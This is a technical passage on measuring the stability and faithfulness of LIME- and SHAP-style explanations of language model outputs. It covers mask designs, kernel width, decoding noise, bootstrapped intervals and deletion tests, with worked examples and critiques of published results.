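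Visani and colleagues write that a high CSI ensures that the coefficients are reliable, but the index counts any overlap between confidence intervals as agreement, however wide the intervals are. Two intervals of equal width overlap unless the coefficients differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, which happens in about 0.6 per cent of pairs if the standard errors are correct. The expected CSI is therefore above 99 whether the analyst uses 50 masks or 50,000, even in the example where two features swap rank in a quarter of the runs.

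A low CSI is more informative, because it means the coefficients vary more than their calculated standard errors imply. Uneven kernel weights can cause this. The formula Visani and colleagues use assumes that errors are larger at masks with less weight. If the errors are equally large at all masks, a run of 100 masks with an effective number of 21 has standard errors about 2.2 times as large as the formula gives, and the CSI falls to about 79.

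### Measuring whether two features can be told apart

A reader of a bar chart usually wants to know whether the first feature really matters more than the second. The CSI can't answer this because it compares each feature only with itself. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, compare different features instead. They run an explanation 50 times, turn the 50 scores of each feature into a smooth distribution, and measure the distance between the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features:

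$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, it equals

$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08, the distance is 0.55 with 100 masks and 0.94 with 1,000.

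An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among its top $k$ features has a distance above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the two features would pass at 1,000 masks but not at 100. Wide distributions therefore lower $k$, whereas wide intervals can't lower the CSI. However, the threshold is arbitrary, and many readers will find it easier to understand the share of runs in which one feature outranks the other.

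Conti and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on four sets of tabular data. For random forests on two of these data sets, SHAP's separability was always 1, and LIME never reached the same $k$. Conti and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's scores being almost identical in every run. The result shows that SHAP's rankings are repeatable but not that they are right, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary list of distinct numbers would also have perfect separability.

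### Intervals without new queries

Repeating an explanation twenty times may take thousands of queries, but bootstrapping needs none beyond the first run. The analyst draws $n$ masks with replacement from those already used, with their output scores and weights, and refits the surrogate. After this is repeated a thousand times, the middle 95 per cent of each coefficient's values form an interval. These intervals reflect both the choice of masks and the decoding noise, and they remain valid when the kernel weights are uneven, a case in which the formula behind the CSI can fail.

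The bootstrap works badly when masks are scarce. A resample contains on average only 63 per cent of the original masks, so 32 masks yield about 20 distinct ones, too few to determine 25 coefficients. An analyst who selects features has to repeat the selection within every resample, or the intervals will be too narrow. The bootstrap also centres its intervals on the one run available, so if that run's estimates are far off, the intervals will be centred in the wrong place. New queries cost money, but they provide an independent check and make the final estimate more precise. A sensible compromise is to bootstrap the first run, run a second seed to see whether its coefficients fall where expected, and then pool the two.

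*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) bootstraps a linear surrogate of a model's behaviour across a whole data set and reports its stability separately from its fidelity. Reporting the two separately is useful, but the stability score compares entire lists of coefficients, which can hide changes in weak features. If the coefficient of "honestly" in the restaurant review changed from 0.05 to −0.05 while the other two stayed at 0.35, that resample would still score 0.83 out of 1. An interval for each coefficient would show that the sign for "honestly" was uncertain.

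Bayesian regression is another way to get intervals from a single run. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, introduced BayesLIME, which keeps LIME's coefficients and adds a credible interval to each, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability if the statistical assumptions hold. In an example from COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, the leading features had overlapping intervals when BayesLIME used 100 altered inputs, but one feature was clearly the most important when it used 2,000.

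BayesLIME can also estimate how many more masks an explanation needs. The analyst starts with a small number of masks $S$ and chooses the precision $W$. For 95 per cent intervals, the number of additional masks is

$$G=\frac{4s_S^2}{\bar\pi_S\,(W/1.96)^2}-S,$$

where $\bar\pi_S$ is the average kernel weight and $s_S^2$ is the average weighted squared error of the surrogate. With equal weights this is the formula $2s/\sqrt n$ solved for $n$. For $s=0.1$, 200 initial masks and $W=0.01$, it gives about 1,340 more. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the middle to either end. An interval with a total width of 0.01 would need about 6,150 masks altogether.

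### Separating mask sampling from decoding noise

When a language model samples its answers at random, a new seed usually changes both the masks and the answers. To measure the decoding noise alone, the analyst keeps one set of masks, sends every altered prompt ten times, and fits a separate surrogate to each round of answers. Any variation in the coefficients must then come from decoding. The analyst then runs ten new seeds with fresh answers to measure the total variation. Since the two sources are independent, their variances add, so subtracting the decoding variance from the total gives the variance due to mask sampling.

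Suppose a coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.04 with fixed masks, due to random decoding, and 0.05 with new seeds. Mask sampling then contributes $\sqrt{0.05^2-0.04^2}$, or 0.03. Averaging four answers per mask halves the decoding part to 0.02 but leaves the mask part unchanged, so the total falls only to $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.02^2}$, or 0.036. Collecting the same number of answers from four times as many masks, with one answer each, would halve both parts and reduce the total to 0.025.

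The analyst could also save the first answer to each altered prompt and reuse it whenever the same mask comes up. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, compare such caching with repeated sampling for Shapley values, the averages on which SHAP is based. With caching, the features' scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the full prompt and for the empty one, while the sum can be off if the model answers afresh each time. But they warn that caching may make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging repeated answers brings the scores closer to the model's expected behaviour, although the sum can still be slightly off.

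Caching can also make a stability test misleading. A prompt with five features has only 32 masks, so a run with a second seed will mostly reuse saved answers. The coefficients may then agree almost perfectly even though fresh answers would have changed them. A test meant to include decoding noise has to start with an empty cache.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove all the noise. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, sent 6,596 differently worded versions of 902 mathematics problems to several models twice, with greedy decoding and identical settings. Between the two runs, the answer changed between right and wrong for 1.2 per cent of the versions with GPT-4.1-Mini and 2.3 per cent with Gemma-3 4B. Faghih and colleagues attribute this to the systems that run the models, which don't always give the same output for the same input. In smaller tests on several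 benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.2 to 4.9 per cent.

These rates are large enough to matter if the output score is a single 1 or 0. The chance that two answers to the same prompt differ is twice the decoding variance, so a rate of 2 per cent means a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 masks, that alone produces a standard error of 0.02, enough for the rank swaps described above. *Biases in the Blind Spot* used greedy decoding and attributed all the variation between seeds to the altered inputs, but a small part of it could have been remaining decoding noise.

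### Earlier ways to choose the number of masks

Researchers first measured these problems on tabular data and images. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data, with 1,000 altered inputs and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. Their method, S-LIME (Stabilized-LIME), is different from the 2022 method *s-LIME*, which tunes the kernel width.

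S-LIME adds a statistical test to the Lasso's selection of features. Whenever the Lasso is about to add a feature, the test compares the two best candidates and estimates how likely a fresh sample is to rank them in the same order. If that isn't likely enough, S-LIME calculates how many samples it needs and starts again with more. By the same reasoning, an analyst who got coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08 with 100 masks would need about 1,080 masks to be 95 per cent confident that another run would rank them the same way. Two features with equal coefficients would never pass the test, so Zhou and colleagues recommend setting an upper limit on the number of samples. If the analyst reaches that limit, they can report the features as tied.

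In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that LIME's explanations of images remained unstable even with more than 2,000 samples. They compared the top 20 image regions across ten seeds and found an average Jaccard index of about 0.4, meaning two runs shared about 11 of the 20. They attribute the instability to very small kernel weights. In their version of the kernel, with 20 features and a width of 0.25, removing a single feature cuts the weight to about one ten-millionth. The regularization penalty then dominates the regression and pushes the coefficients towards zero. They instead draw masks with probability proportional to the kernel and weight them equally, which gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

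This cause matters less for LIME's standard text software at its default width, because a mask that removes half the words still has a weight of about 0.50.

Tan and colleagues also proved that LIME's coefficients come within a distance $\epsilon$ of their long-run values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of samples is of the order of

$$\epsilon^{-2}\,d^{9}\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\delta),$$

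where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. For 20 features and a width of 0.25, this is more than $10^{100}$. The bound is sufficient but not necessary: that many samples would guarantee stability, but far fewer may be enough. The corresponding bound for their own method exceeds $10^{30}$ with the same settings, even though a few hundred samples worked in practice. Neither bound can tell an analyst how many queries to buy. The standard error from a pilot run can.

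### Training seeds and edited prompts

The random seed of an explanation is different from the seed used to train a model. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a small language model on the same data with different training seeds. They explained each copy's predictions with a deterministic method that traces a prediction back through the network, so any differences between the explanations had to come from training. They measured the average correlation between each copy's explanation and the mean explanation of the others.

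When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other always contained "James", the explanations were almost identical across copies. When Loncour and colleagues replaced "James" with random words, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. Only the absence of "John" then distinguished the class, and the method can't score a missing word.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a related result for word rankings based on attention, a model's internal weighting of its input. The order flipped in 14.5 per cent of neighbouring token pairs between fine-tuning seeds, and in 88 per cent when the researchers added random noise to the model's parameters. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

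A researcher has to rule out noise from the explanation method before attributing such differences to training. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression, while LIME adds variation of its own. A user can explain one deployed model without retraining it, but a claim that models trained on certain data rely on a certain word needs evidence from several training seeds.

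A third kind of instability appears when the prompt changes slightly. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of symptoms, then compared LIME's explanations before and after. The similarity of the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. With the most sensitive measure, nearly every attempt to disrupt an explanation succeeded, which Burger and colleagues attribute to LIME's randomness. An analyst should therefore first explain the unedited prompt with several seeds, and attribute a difference to the edit only if it is larger than the differences between seeds.

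Even a real difference between explanations may come from the model, because rewording a prompt can change the model's behaviour. Faghih and colleagues compared Qwen-3 8B's answers to questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Two randomly sampled answers to the same wording differed in correctness in 6.6 per cent of cases, and answers to different wordings differed in 17.2 per cent. When the model responds differently to the new wording, a good explanation should change too.

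### What more masks can't fix

With enough masks, any coefficient becomes stable, even one that describes the model badly. Slack and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the uncertainty in BayesLIME's coefficients falls to zero while the error from using a linear surrogate remains. Visani and colleagues concede that stable explanations may still misrepresent the model's behaviour.

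In the restaurant review, "honestly" has a coefficient of +0.05, although deleting it from the review raises the score by 0.1. The residual standard deviation is 0.05, so with 100 balanced masks the standard error is 0.01 and a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.07. The coefficient would be negative in fewer than one run in a million. An analyst who repeated the explanation twenty times would get the same wrong sign every time, and using a thousand masks would narrow the interval without correcting the sign.

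## Repeating the explanation with another design

A new seed gives new masks drawn by the same rules. If those rules distort the coefficients, every seed will distort them in the same way. To find such an error, the analyst has to change the design: the features, the replacement text, the way of choosing masks or the kernel width.

### Sixteen masks and three answers

Suppose a language model has to classify this review as positive or negative: "We went on Tuesday with my cousin. It is not true that the food was not good." The output score is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The features are the first "not", the second "not", "on Tuesday" and "with my cousin". Their mask entries are $x_1$ to $x_4$, coded here as +1 if the mask keeps the feature and −1 if the mask removes it.

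The review is positive if it contains both "nots" or neither, and negative if it contains only one. The day and the cousin make no difference, so the output is $y=x_1x_2$.

Four features allow 16 masks. To save queries, the analyst sends only the eight that satisfy $x_4=x_1x_2$. Each row of the table stands for two prompts, one with "on Tuesday" and one without.

| First "not" | Second "not" | "with my cousin" | Output |
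|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | kept | 1 |
| kept | removed | removed | −1 |
| removed | kept | removed | −1 |
| removed | removed | kept | 1 |

In all eight prompts, the output equals $x_4$. With equal weights, the regression gives "with my cousin" a coefficient of 1 and everything else 0, and R-squared is 1. In the other eight masks, $x_4=-x_1x_2$, so the coefficient for "with my cousin" is −1 and R-squared is again 1. With all 16 masks, every coefficient and R-squared are 0.

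The design can't separate the effect of the cousin from the joint effect of the two "nots" because they change together in every prompt, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

If the analyst draws 100 masks at random from the first eight, every seed will give the cousin a coefficient of 1, and R-squared on held-out masks from the same eight will also be 1. The error shows up on fresh masks from the full set, where the surrogate is right on half of them and off by 2 on the other half. The mean squared error is therefore 2 and the output's variance is 1, so R-squared is 1 − 2/1 = −1.

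The eight-mask design keeps each feature in half of the prompts and each pair of features together in a quarter of them. Its fault appears only in a product of three entries. The sum of $x_1x_2x_4$ is 8 over the first eight masks, −8 over the other eight and 0 over all 16. An analyst can compute such sums before sending any prompts, and a computer can immediately check all 1,140 triples of 20 features. If the budget allows only eight prompts, the rule $x_4=x_1x_2x_3$ is better because it gives every feature a coefficient of 0, as the full set does.

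### The value that more masks approach

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of masks grows. Without the ridge penalty, these values are

$$\beta=\big(E[\pi zz^{\top}]\big)^{-1}E[\pi z f(z)],$$

where $z$ is a mask with an extra 1 in front for the intercept, $\pi$ is its kernel weight and $f(z)$ is the model's output. Each $E$ is an average over all the masks that the design can produce, according to their probabilities. A seed affects only how well a finite sample estimates these averages. The design determines what the averages are, so two designs can both be perfectly stable at different values.

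In one of their reviews, the coefficient for the word "came" changes sign with the kernel width. It is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default of 0.25 is only just on the positive side.

The values that LIME's coefficients converge to also depend on the replacement text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives these coefficients for a small attention-based classifier. Up to a constant and a small error, a word's coefficient is the word's contribution to the output minus the replacement token's contribution.

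### Feature size

Larger features leave more readable text and need fewer masks, but they can also change the explanation. If the analyst merges the two "nots" into one feature, removing that feature leaves the review positive, so its coefficient is 0. Yet removing either "not" alone reverses the output. Splitting a feature can also hide an influence. If a sentence states a fact twice, removing either phrase may do nothing, while removing the whole sentence changes the model's answer. The coefficients of a sentence's words therefore needn't add up to the sentence's coefficient.

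The best starting point is the unit the reader will ask about. If an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's name mattered, that unit is all occurrences of the name together, including the one in the email address.

### Deletion or replacement

Deletion requires no invented text, and it shows what the model would have answered if the user had left something out, which is something people ask about. Its drawback is that the remaining text is broken.

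Replacing a word with a blank keeps the remaining words in place, but the model has to treat the blank as a gap. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and claims that this removes their meaning without making the input unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses a mask token, but its model was trained to fill in masked words and so learned to treat the token as missing information. Ordinary language models are trained to predict the next token, with no symbol for absence, so the claim may not hold for them. *DeltaTrace* (2026) instead substitutes the internal representation of the end-of-text marker, which presumably has a meaning of its own for the model.

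Blanks can also change how the surrounding text is split into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) replaced letters in DNA sequences with the letter N. The model split a 512-letter sequence into about 112 tokens on average, but into 446 after 300 replacements. The output then reflected the new segmentation as well as the missing letters. A row of underscores in a prompt could have a similar effect, and comparing token counts before and after can help detect it.

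Real words avoid these problems, but the coefficient then depends on which words the analyst chooses. Suppose a model gives "The food was terrible" a probability of 0.05 of being positive. These are invented results for four replacements:

| Replacement for "terrible" | Probability of "positive" | Apparent effect of "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| "awful" | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| "Italian" | 0.60 | −0.55 |
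| "excellent" | 0.97 | −0.92 |

All four effects are correct. Each compares "terrible" with something different.

### Fluent rewrites in LIME-LLM

Mihaila and colleagues developed LIME-LLM to replace broken text with fluent text. A mask selects the words to change, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps without altering the other words. It writes 20 versions of each text, ten meant to keep the classifier's original label and ten meant to push the classifier towards a different one. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted linear surrogate as usual, with a kernel that averages two similarity measures, one based on shared words and one on embeddings.

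The researchers explained the predictions of BERT classifiers on 150 short texts, 50 each from the data sets SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). They used only texts that BERT had classified correctly, and compared each explanation with the words that people had marked as justifying the label. Their main measure was the AUC, here the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one.

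| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Integrated Gradients needs access to the network's internals. LLiMe has a language model paraphrase the text freely, so many words change at once.

LIME-LLM has the highest value on every data set, and Mihaila and colleagues report gains of 34 to 135 per cent over LIME. But on two of the three data sets, LIME scores well below chance, which is about 0.5. Reversing its rankings would give scores of 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, both better than LIME-LLM's. LIME's actual score of 0.255 on CoLA means that it found many of the marked words but put them at the wrong end of the list.

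One possible cause is that LIME explained the wrong class. Unless the analyst specifies a class, its software explains class number 1, which in the usual numbering is "acceptable" for CoLA, "normal" for HateXplain and "positive" for SST-2. This would reverse the rankings for every CoLA and HateXplain text and for the negative half of the SST-2 texts, which roughly matches the pattern in the table. This explanation is a conjecture, but until someone rules it out, the comparison with LIME can't support a claim about broken text. The comparison with SHAP is more informative because SHAP also deletes words. LIME-LLM is ahead of SHAP by 0.05 to 0.15.

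Fluency may not explain that lead either. LIME-LLM preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, so the design favours them before the classifier has made any predictions. It also often replaces them with their opposites, as in the last row of the "terrible" table, so a word can get a large coefficient because the rewriting model found a strong opposite for it.

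The rewriting model is part of the design. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, the value for SST-2 falls from 0.681 to 0.578. Some models may also refuse the task. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the HateXplain posts, probably because of safety filters. The choice of kernel also affects the value. Shared words alone did better than the mixed kernel on CoLA (0.622), as did embeddings alone on SST-2 (0.697), although Mihaila and colleagues write that their mixed kernel works best.

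An explanation that agrees with human-marked words is plausible, but the agreement doesn't show that the classifier used those words, even when its prediction is correct. In the newsgroup example, a correct explanation identified "Posting", which no annotator would have marked as evidence of atheism.

### One at a time, at random or in pairs

The simplest scheme removes one feature at a time. The effect of feature $i$ is the output for the full prompt minus the output without $i$, so $d$ features need only $d+1$ queries. In the review with the cousin, this gives 2 for each "not" and 0 for the other two features, which is what most readers would want to know. The scheme misses features that can substitute for each other, as in the OR model, and it computes each effect from only two outputs.

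*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that when errors change the outputs, the overall change in the effects is at most a constant times the overall change in the outputs. For 20 features, this constant is $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6, when the analyst removes one feature at a time. It is about 0.3 for Shapley values and 0.002 for Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect equally over all combinations of the others. The Shapley and Banzhaf figures assume that the analyst queries all of the million or so masks, so the practical advantage is much smaller.

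Random masks have a different advantage because they reveal aliasing that a fixed design hides. In 100 random masks, the correlation between $x_4$ and $x_1x_2$ is typically about ±0.1 and changes with the seed. The analyst can therefore see the aliasing as disagreement between seeds and reduce it with more masks.

Paired masks remove part of the problem. For every mask, the analyst also sends its opposite, which keeps what the first mask removes and removes what it keeps. Reversing all the signs leaves $x_1x_2$ unchanged but reverses $x_4$, so joint effects of two features cancel when the analyst subtracts one answer from the other. The opposites of the eight masks in the example are the eight that were missing. Pairing suits designs that keep about half the text, because the opposite of a mask that removes one sentence keeps only that sentence.

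### Balanced designs for prompts

A factorial design uses every combination of features, and a fractional one uses a chosen subset of them, such as the eight masks above. Neither is practical if each prompt may contain only a few of many optional instructions. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) develop designs for this case, in which each of $n$ prompts contains exactly $k$ of $p$ instructions. In a balanced design, each instruction appears $nk/p$ times and each pair appears together $nk(k-1)/(p(p-1))$ times. The method starts from one set of prompts and repeatedly swaps an instruction in a prompt for one it lacks, keeping the swaps that make these counts more even. A weight sets the importance of the single counts relative to the pair counts.

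Xie and colleagues tested nine designs on Llama 3.1 8B with 15 instructions, such as "Think through this step by step." Each design had 21 prompts with three instructions each, and the output score was the percentage of correct answers to the same 200 school mathematics problems. For some designs, the researchers tuned the weight with a pilot experiment and an assumed number of instructions that matter. They analysed the results with a lasso followed by least squares, and separately with a regression on all 15 instructions. These are five of the nine designs:

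| Design | R-squared, selected instructions | R-squared, all 15 | Instructions flagged by both analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, tuned for three | 0.91 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Balanced, tuned for four | 0.86 | 0.94 | 4 |
| Balanced, tuned for five | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Balanced, not tuned | 0.18 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1 |

R-squared for the selected instructions ranged from 0.18 to 0.91, even though the model, task and number of prompts stayed the same. The values for all 15 instructions overstate the quality of the fit, because with 21 prompts a fit to pure noise has an expected R-squared of 0.70.

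Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Xie and colleagues report that the 15 instructions appear equally often in four designs, but this is impossible because the 21 prompts have 63 places for instructions, and 63 is not divisible by 15. They also write that all three tuned designs identified three or four instructions in both analyses, but their table lists none for one of those designs.

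They then tested the coefficients on new problems. For each design, they combined the three instructions with the lowest coefficients and compared the result with a prompt without instructions, which got about 83 per cent right. Accuracy fell by 4.2 to 7.1 percentage points for eight designs, as predicted, the exception being the design with the R-squared of 0.91. The three instructions with the highest coefficients raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, and the random design did as well as one of the tuned ones. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that tuning finds helpful instructions.

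Repeating the explanation with another design shows which findings still hold. The instructions to set up equations and to organise the information in a table ranked among the three most harmful under nearly all the designs. The weak positive effects depended on the design.

Balance alone wouldn't have prevented the error with the cousin, since those eight masks are perfectly balanced for single features and pairs. An analyst who uses a balanced design should still check the triples.

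### Kernel width and OptiLIME

*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) finds no widely accepted criterion for choosing the kernel width on real data, and *Green LIME* (2025) says a reasonable width is difficult, if not impossible, to choose when the shape of the model's response is unknown. In *Regional Explanations* (2026), even a slight change in width reversed the sign of 20 per cent of LIME's coefficients for a random forest trained on German credit data.

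Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, propose choosing the kernel width automatically. They argue that R-squared should fall as the kernel widens, because a linear surrogate fits a smooth curve better over a short stretch. Stability should rise, because more widely spread points determine a slope more precisely. R-squared and their Coefficients Stability Index behaved this way on a toy curve with one variable. The user sets a target R-squared, and OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that comes closest to it. If R-squared falls steadily with width, this is the widest kernel that meets the target, and therefore the most stable one.

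The user chooses the target. Visani and colleagues call 0.9 reasonable and use it for a model that predicts the risk of death from medical data. They don't test whether the resulting coefficients are closer to known effects than those at other widths.

In such a test on the two-word emails, R-squared for the AND model falls from nearly 1 with a very narrow kernel to 0.67 with equal weights, as OptiLIME assumes. A target of 0.9 gives coefficients of 0.82, fairly close to the true effect of 1 for deleting either word. For the OR model, R-squared rises from nearly 0 to 0.67 as the kernel widens, so it never reaches the target. OptiLIME would choose the widest kernel because it comes closest, but that width also gives the largest error. Its coefficients are 0.5, while the true effect of deleting either word is 0. A narrow kernel would have given about 0.1.

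The argument for OptiLIME assumes that one can get as close to the input as necessary. With masks, the closest altered prompt already differs from the input by one whole feature, and R-squared is not guaranteed to fall as the distance increases from there.

A separate kernel width for each input also makes explanations hard to compare. In the medical data, an extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. But OptiLIME had chosen a wider kernel for the older patient, so part of the difference may come from the kernel width.

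### When two designs disagree

LIME's defenders can reply that such disagreements don't make it unreliable, because two designs may give correct answers to different questions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) formalise this reply in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that eight explanation methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and the removal of single features, all approximate the model with a simpler one. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood where they approximate the model and how they measure the error.

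Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be good everywhere if the model is more complicated than the surrogate. For each kind of surrogate, there is a minimum worst-case error over all inputs. However well a surrogate of that kind fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least that minimum. For the review with the cousin, the minimum is a squared error of 1, and the surrogate that fitted the first eight masks perfectly has a squared error of 4 on the others. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until the analyst specifies a neighbourhood.

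The reply applies to many of the disagreements above. Removing one feature at a time gives each "not" an effect of 2, while averaging over all 16 masks gives 0. The first result is the effect in the review as written, and the second is the average effect across its variants. In the experiment with the 15 instructions, every prompt contained exactly three, so adding one meant leaving out another. Those coefficients compare an instruction with its possible substitutes, while a test of single instructions compares it with its absence.

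But the reply doesn't justify every disagreement. The coefficient of 1 for "with my cousin" correctly describes eight prompts, yet adding or removing that phrase doesn't change the output in any version of the review. Shapley values, Banzhaf values and the removal of single features all compare prompts that differ in one feature and average the differences, so a feature that never affects the output gets 0 from each of them. The aliased design compares prompts in which the phrase and one of the "nots" change together, so its coefficient isn't an average of the phrase's effects under any weighting.

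An analyst with two conflicting coefficients should therefore first write down what each one compares. *DeltaTrace* sets a good example by stating at the outset that it measures how masking selected prompt tokens changes the model's score for a fixed piece of its response. If the coefficients answer different questions, the analyst can keep both and report each with its question. If they answer the same question, at least one design has a fault, probably aliasing, too few masks or a strong penalty.

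### Alternative designs worth running

Suppose the main explanation of a 20-sentence prompt uses 200 masks, each deleting two or three sentences. Five alternative designs cover most of the choices discussed above.

| Alternative | New queries | What the analyst is looking for |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the same answers with half and double the kernel width | 0 | Coefficients that change sign with the width |
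| Remove each sentence alone | up to 20 | Effects in the original prompt that averaging hides |
| Split the top three sentences into phrases and remove each phrase alone | about 10 | Opposite effects within a sentence |
| Send 50 masks that keep about half the sentences, along with their opposites | 100 | Sentences that can replace one another, and aliasing with pairs |
| Repeat the 200 masks with neutral sentences in place of the deleted ones | 200 | Effects of gaps in the text |

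Each alternative should change one part of the design and as little else as possible, or the analyst won't know what caused a difference. Using the same masks with new replacement text is especially useful because the analyst can compare the answers mask by mask. The analyst can attribute a difference to the design only if it is larger than the differences between seeds. If 330 extra queries are too many, the analyst can run only the first two alternatives, which need at most 20.

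The analyst should choose the alternatives before seeing any results and report all of them. An analyst who can choose from six sets of coefficients can easily find one that supports the expected conclusion.

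## Testing the explanation's claims on the model itself

A coefficient of 0.20 for a word implies that the model's score will fall by 0.20 when the word is deleted from the prompt. R-squared summarizes the fit across many such predictions, and repeated runs show only whether the coefficient stays the same. The analyst has to delete the word and run the prompt again to test this particular prediction.

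### Deleting single features and pairs

To predict the effect of a deletion, the analyst adds up the coefficients of the deleted features. For a set $S$ of features, the predicted and measured drops are

$$\hat\Delta_S=\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j,\qquad \Delta_S=f(\text{original})-f(\text{original without }S),$$

where $f$ is the model's output score. If the score is a logit, the analyst subtracts the coefficients from the original logit and converts the result back to a probability. A coefficient of 1.2 then lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.73, but one of 0.99 only to 0.97.

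Suppose the surrogate has coefficients of 0.30 and 0.20 for two words, and the analyst deletes each word alone and then both together.

| Deleted | Predicted drop | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Second word | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Both words | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The predicted total effect of deleting both words matches the model's behavior, but the prediction for the second word alone is wrong, since deleting only that word from the original prompt barely changes the output. An analyst who had only deleted both words together would have missed the error.

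The three measurements also show its cause. Once the first word is gone, deleting the second lowers the score by a further 0.52 − 0.31 = 0.21, which is close to its coefficient. The second word can therefore partly replace the first, and it matters mainly when the first is missing. Single deletions alone would have misled in the opposite way, because deleting only the second word lowers the score by just 0.02, which makes it look irrelevant.

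For a prompt with 20 features, the analyst can delete each feature alone and then test the ten pairs formed by the five features with the largest coefficients, which takes 30 queries. Features with coefficients near zero belong in the test too, because an influence that the surrogate missed can only show up there. If the model samples its answers, the analyst needs to run each prompt repeatedly. For yes-or-no answers with a probability near 0.9, about 100 answers to each prompt reduce the standard error of the drop in probability to roughly 0.05, which is enough to tell a drop of 0.02 from one of 0.20.

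A surrogate may be unnecessary when the prompt is short and the question is about single deletions, because 20 queries measure those effects directly. It is more useful when there are many features or when features can replace one another, because the analyst can use it to choose which deletions to try.

Deleting words can leave broken text, as the surrogate's own perturbations can, so the predicted and measured drops can agree simply because any deletion would have lowered the score. As a control, the analyst can delete a few words that should not matter. If removing "the" lowers the score by 0.05, a drop of 0.06 from removing the word of interest is little evidence that the word matters. The analyst can also repeat the main deletions using neutral replacements, or rewrite the text as in LAMP's test, although a rewrite usually changes more than one thing.

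A small drop also doesn't mean that the deleted text is irrelevant to the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation passage that correctly supports an answer about a programming library. A model that learned the same fact in training can give the same answer without the passage. To study this, they compared passage rankings before and after fine-tuning three models on some of the material. The rankings changed considerably, with an average overlap of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

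Trinh and colleagues count this change against the explanation methods, arguing that a passage should keep its score if it contributes to the answer. The argument is doubtful if the explanation is meant to show what the model depends on. A model that has learned a fact relies less on the passage, so a faithful score should fall. But a reader who wants to know whether the passage supports the answer needs a different test.

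### Removing features in order of importance

In a ranking test, the analyst removes the feature with the largest coefficient, then the features with the two largest coefficients, then the three largest, and so on, and plots the fall in the output score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls early and the area under the curve is large.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated MExGen in this way on summaries of news articles (XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail) and questions about short passages (SQuAD). They used 500 or 1,000 texts for each combination of model and data set, and calculated the area up to the point where 20 per cent of the tokens had been removed. The table compares MExGen's variant of LIME, the removal of one unit at a time, and PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores spans of tokens.

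| Data and model | MExGen's LIME | One at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM, Llama-3 8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
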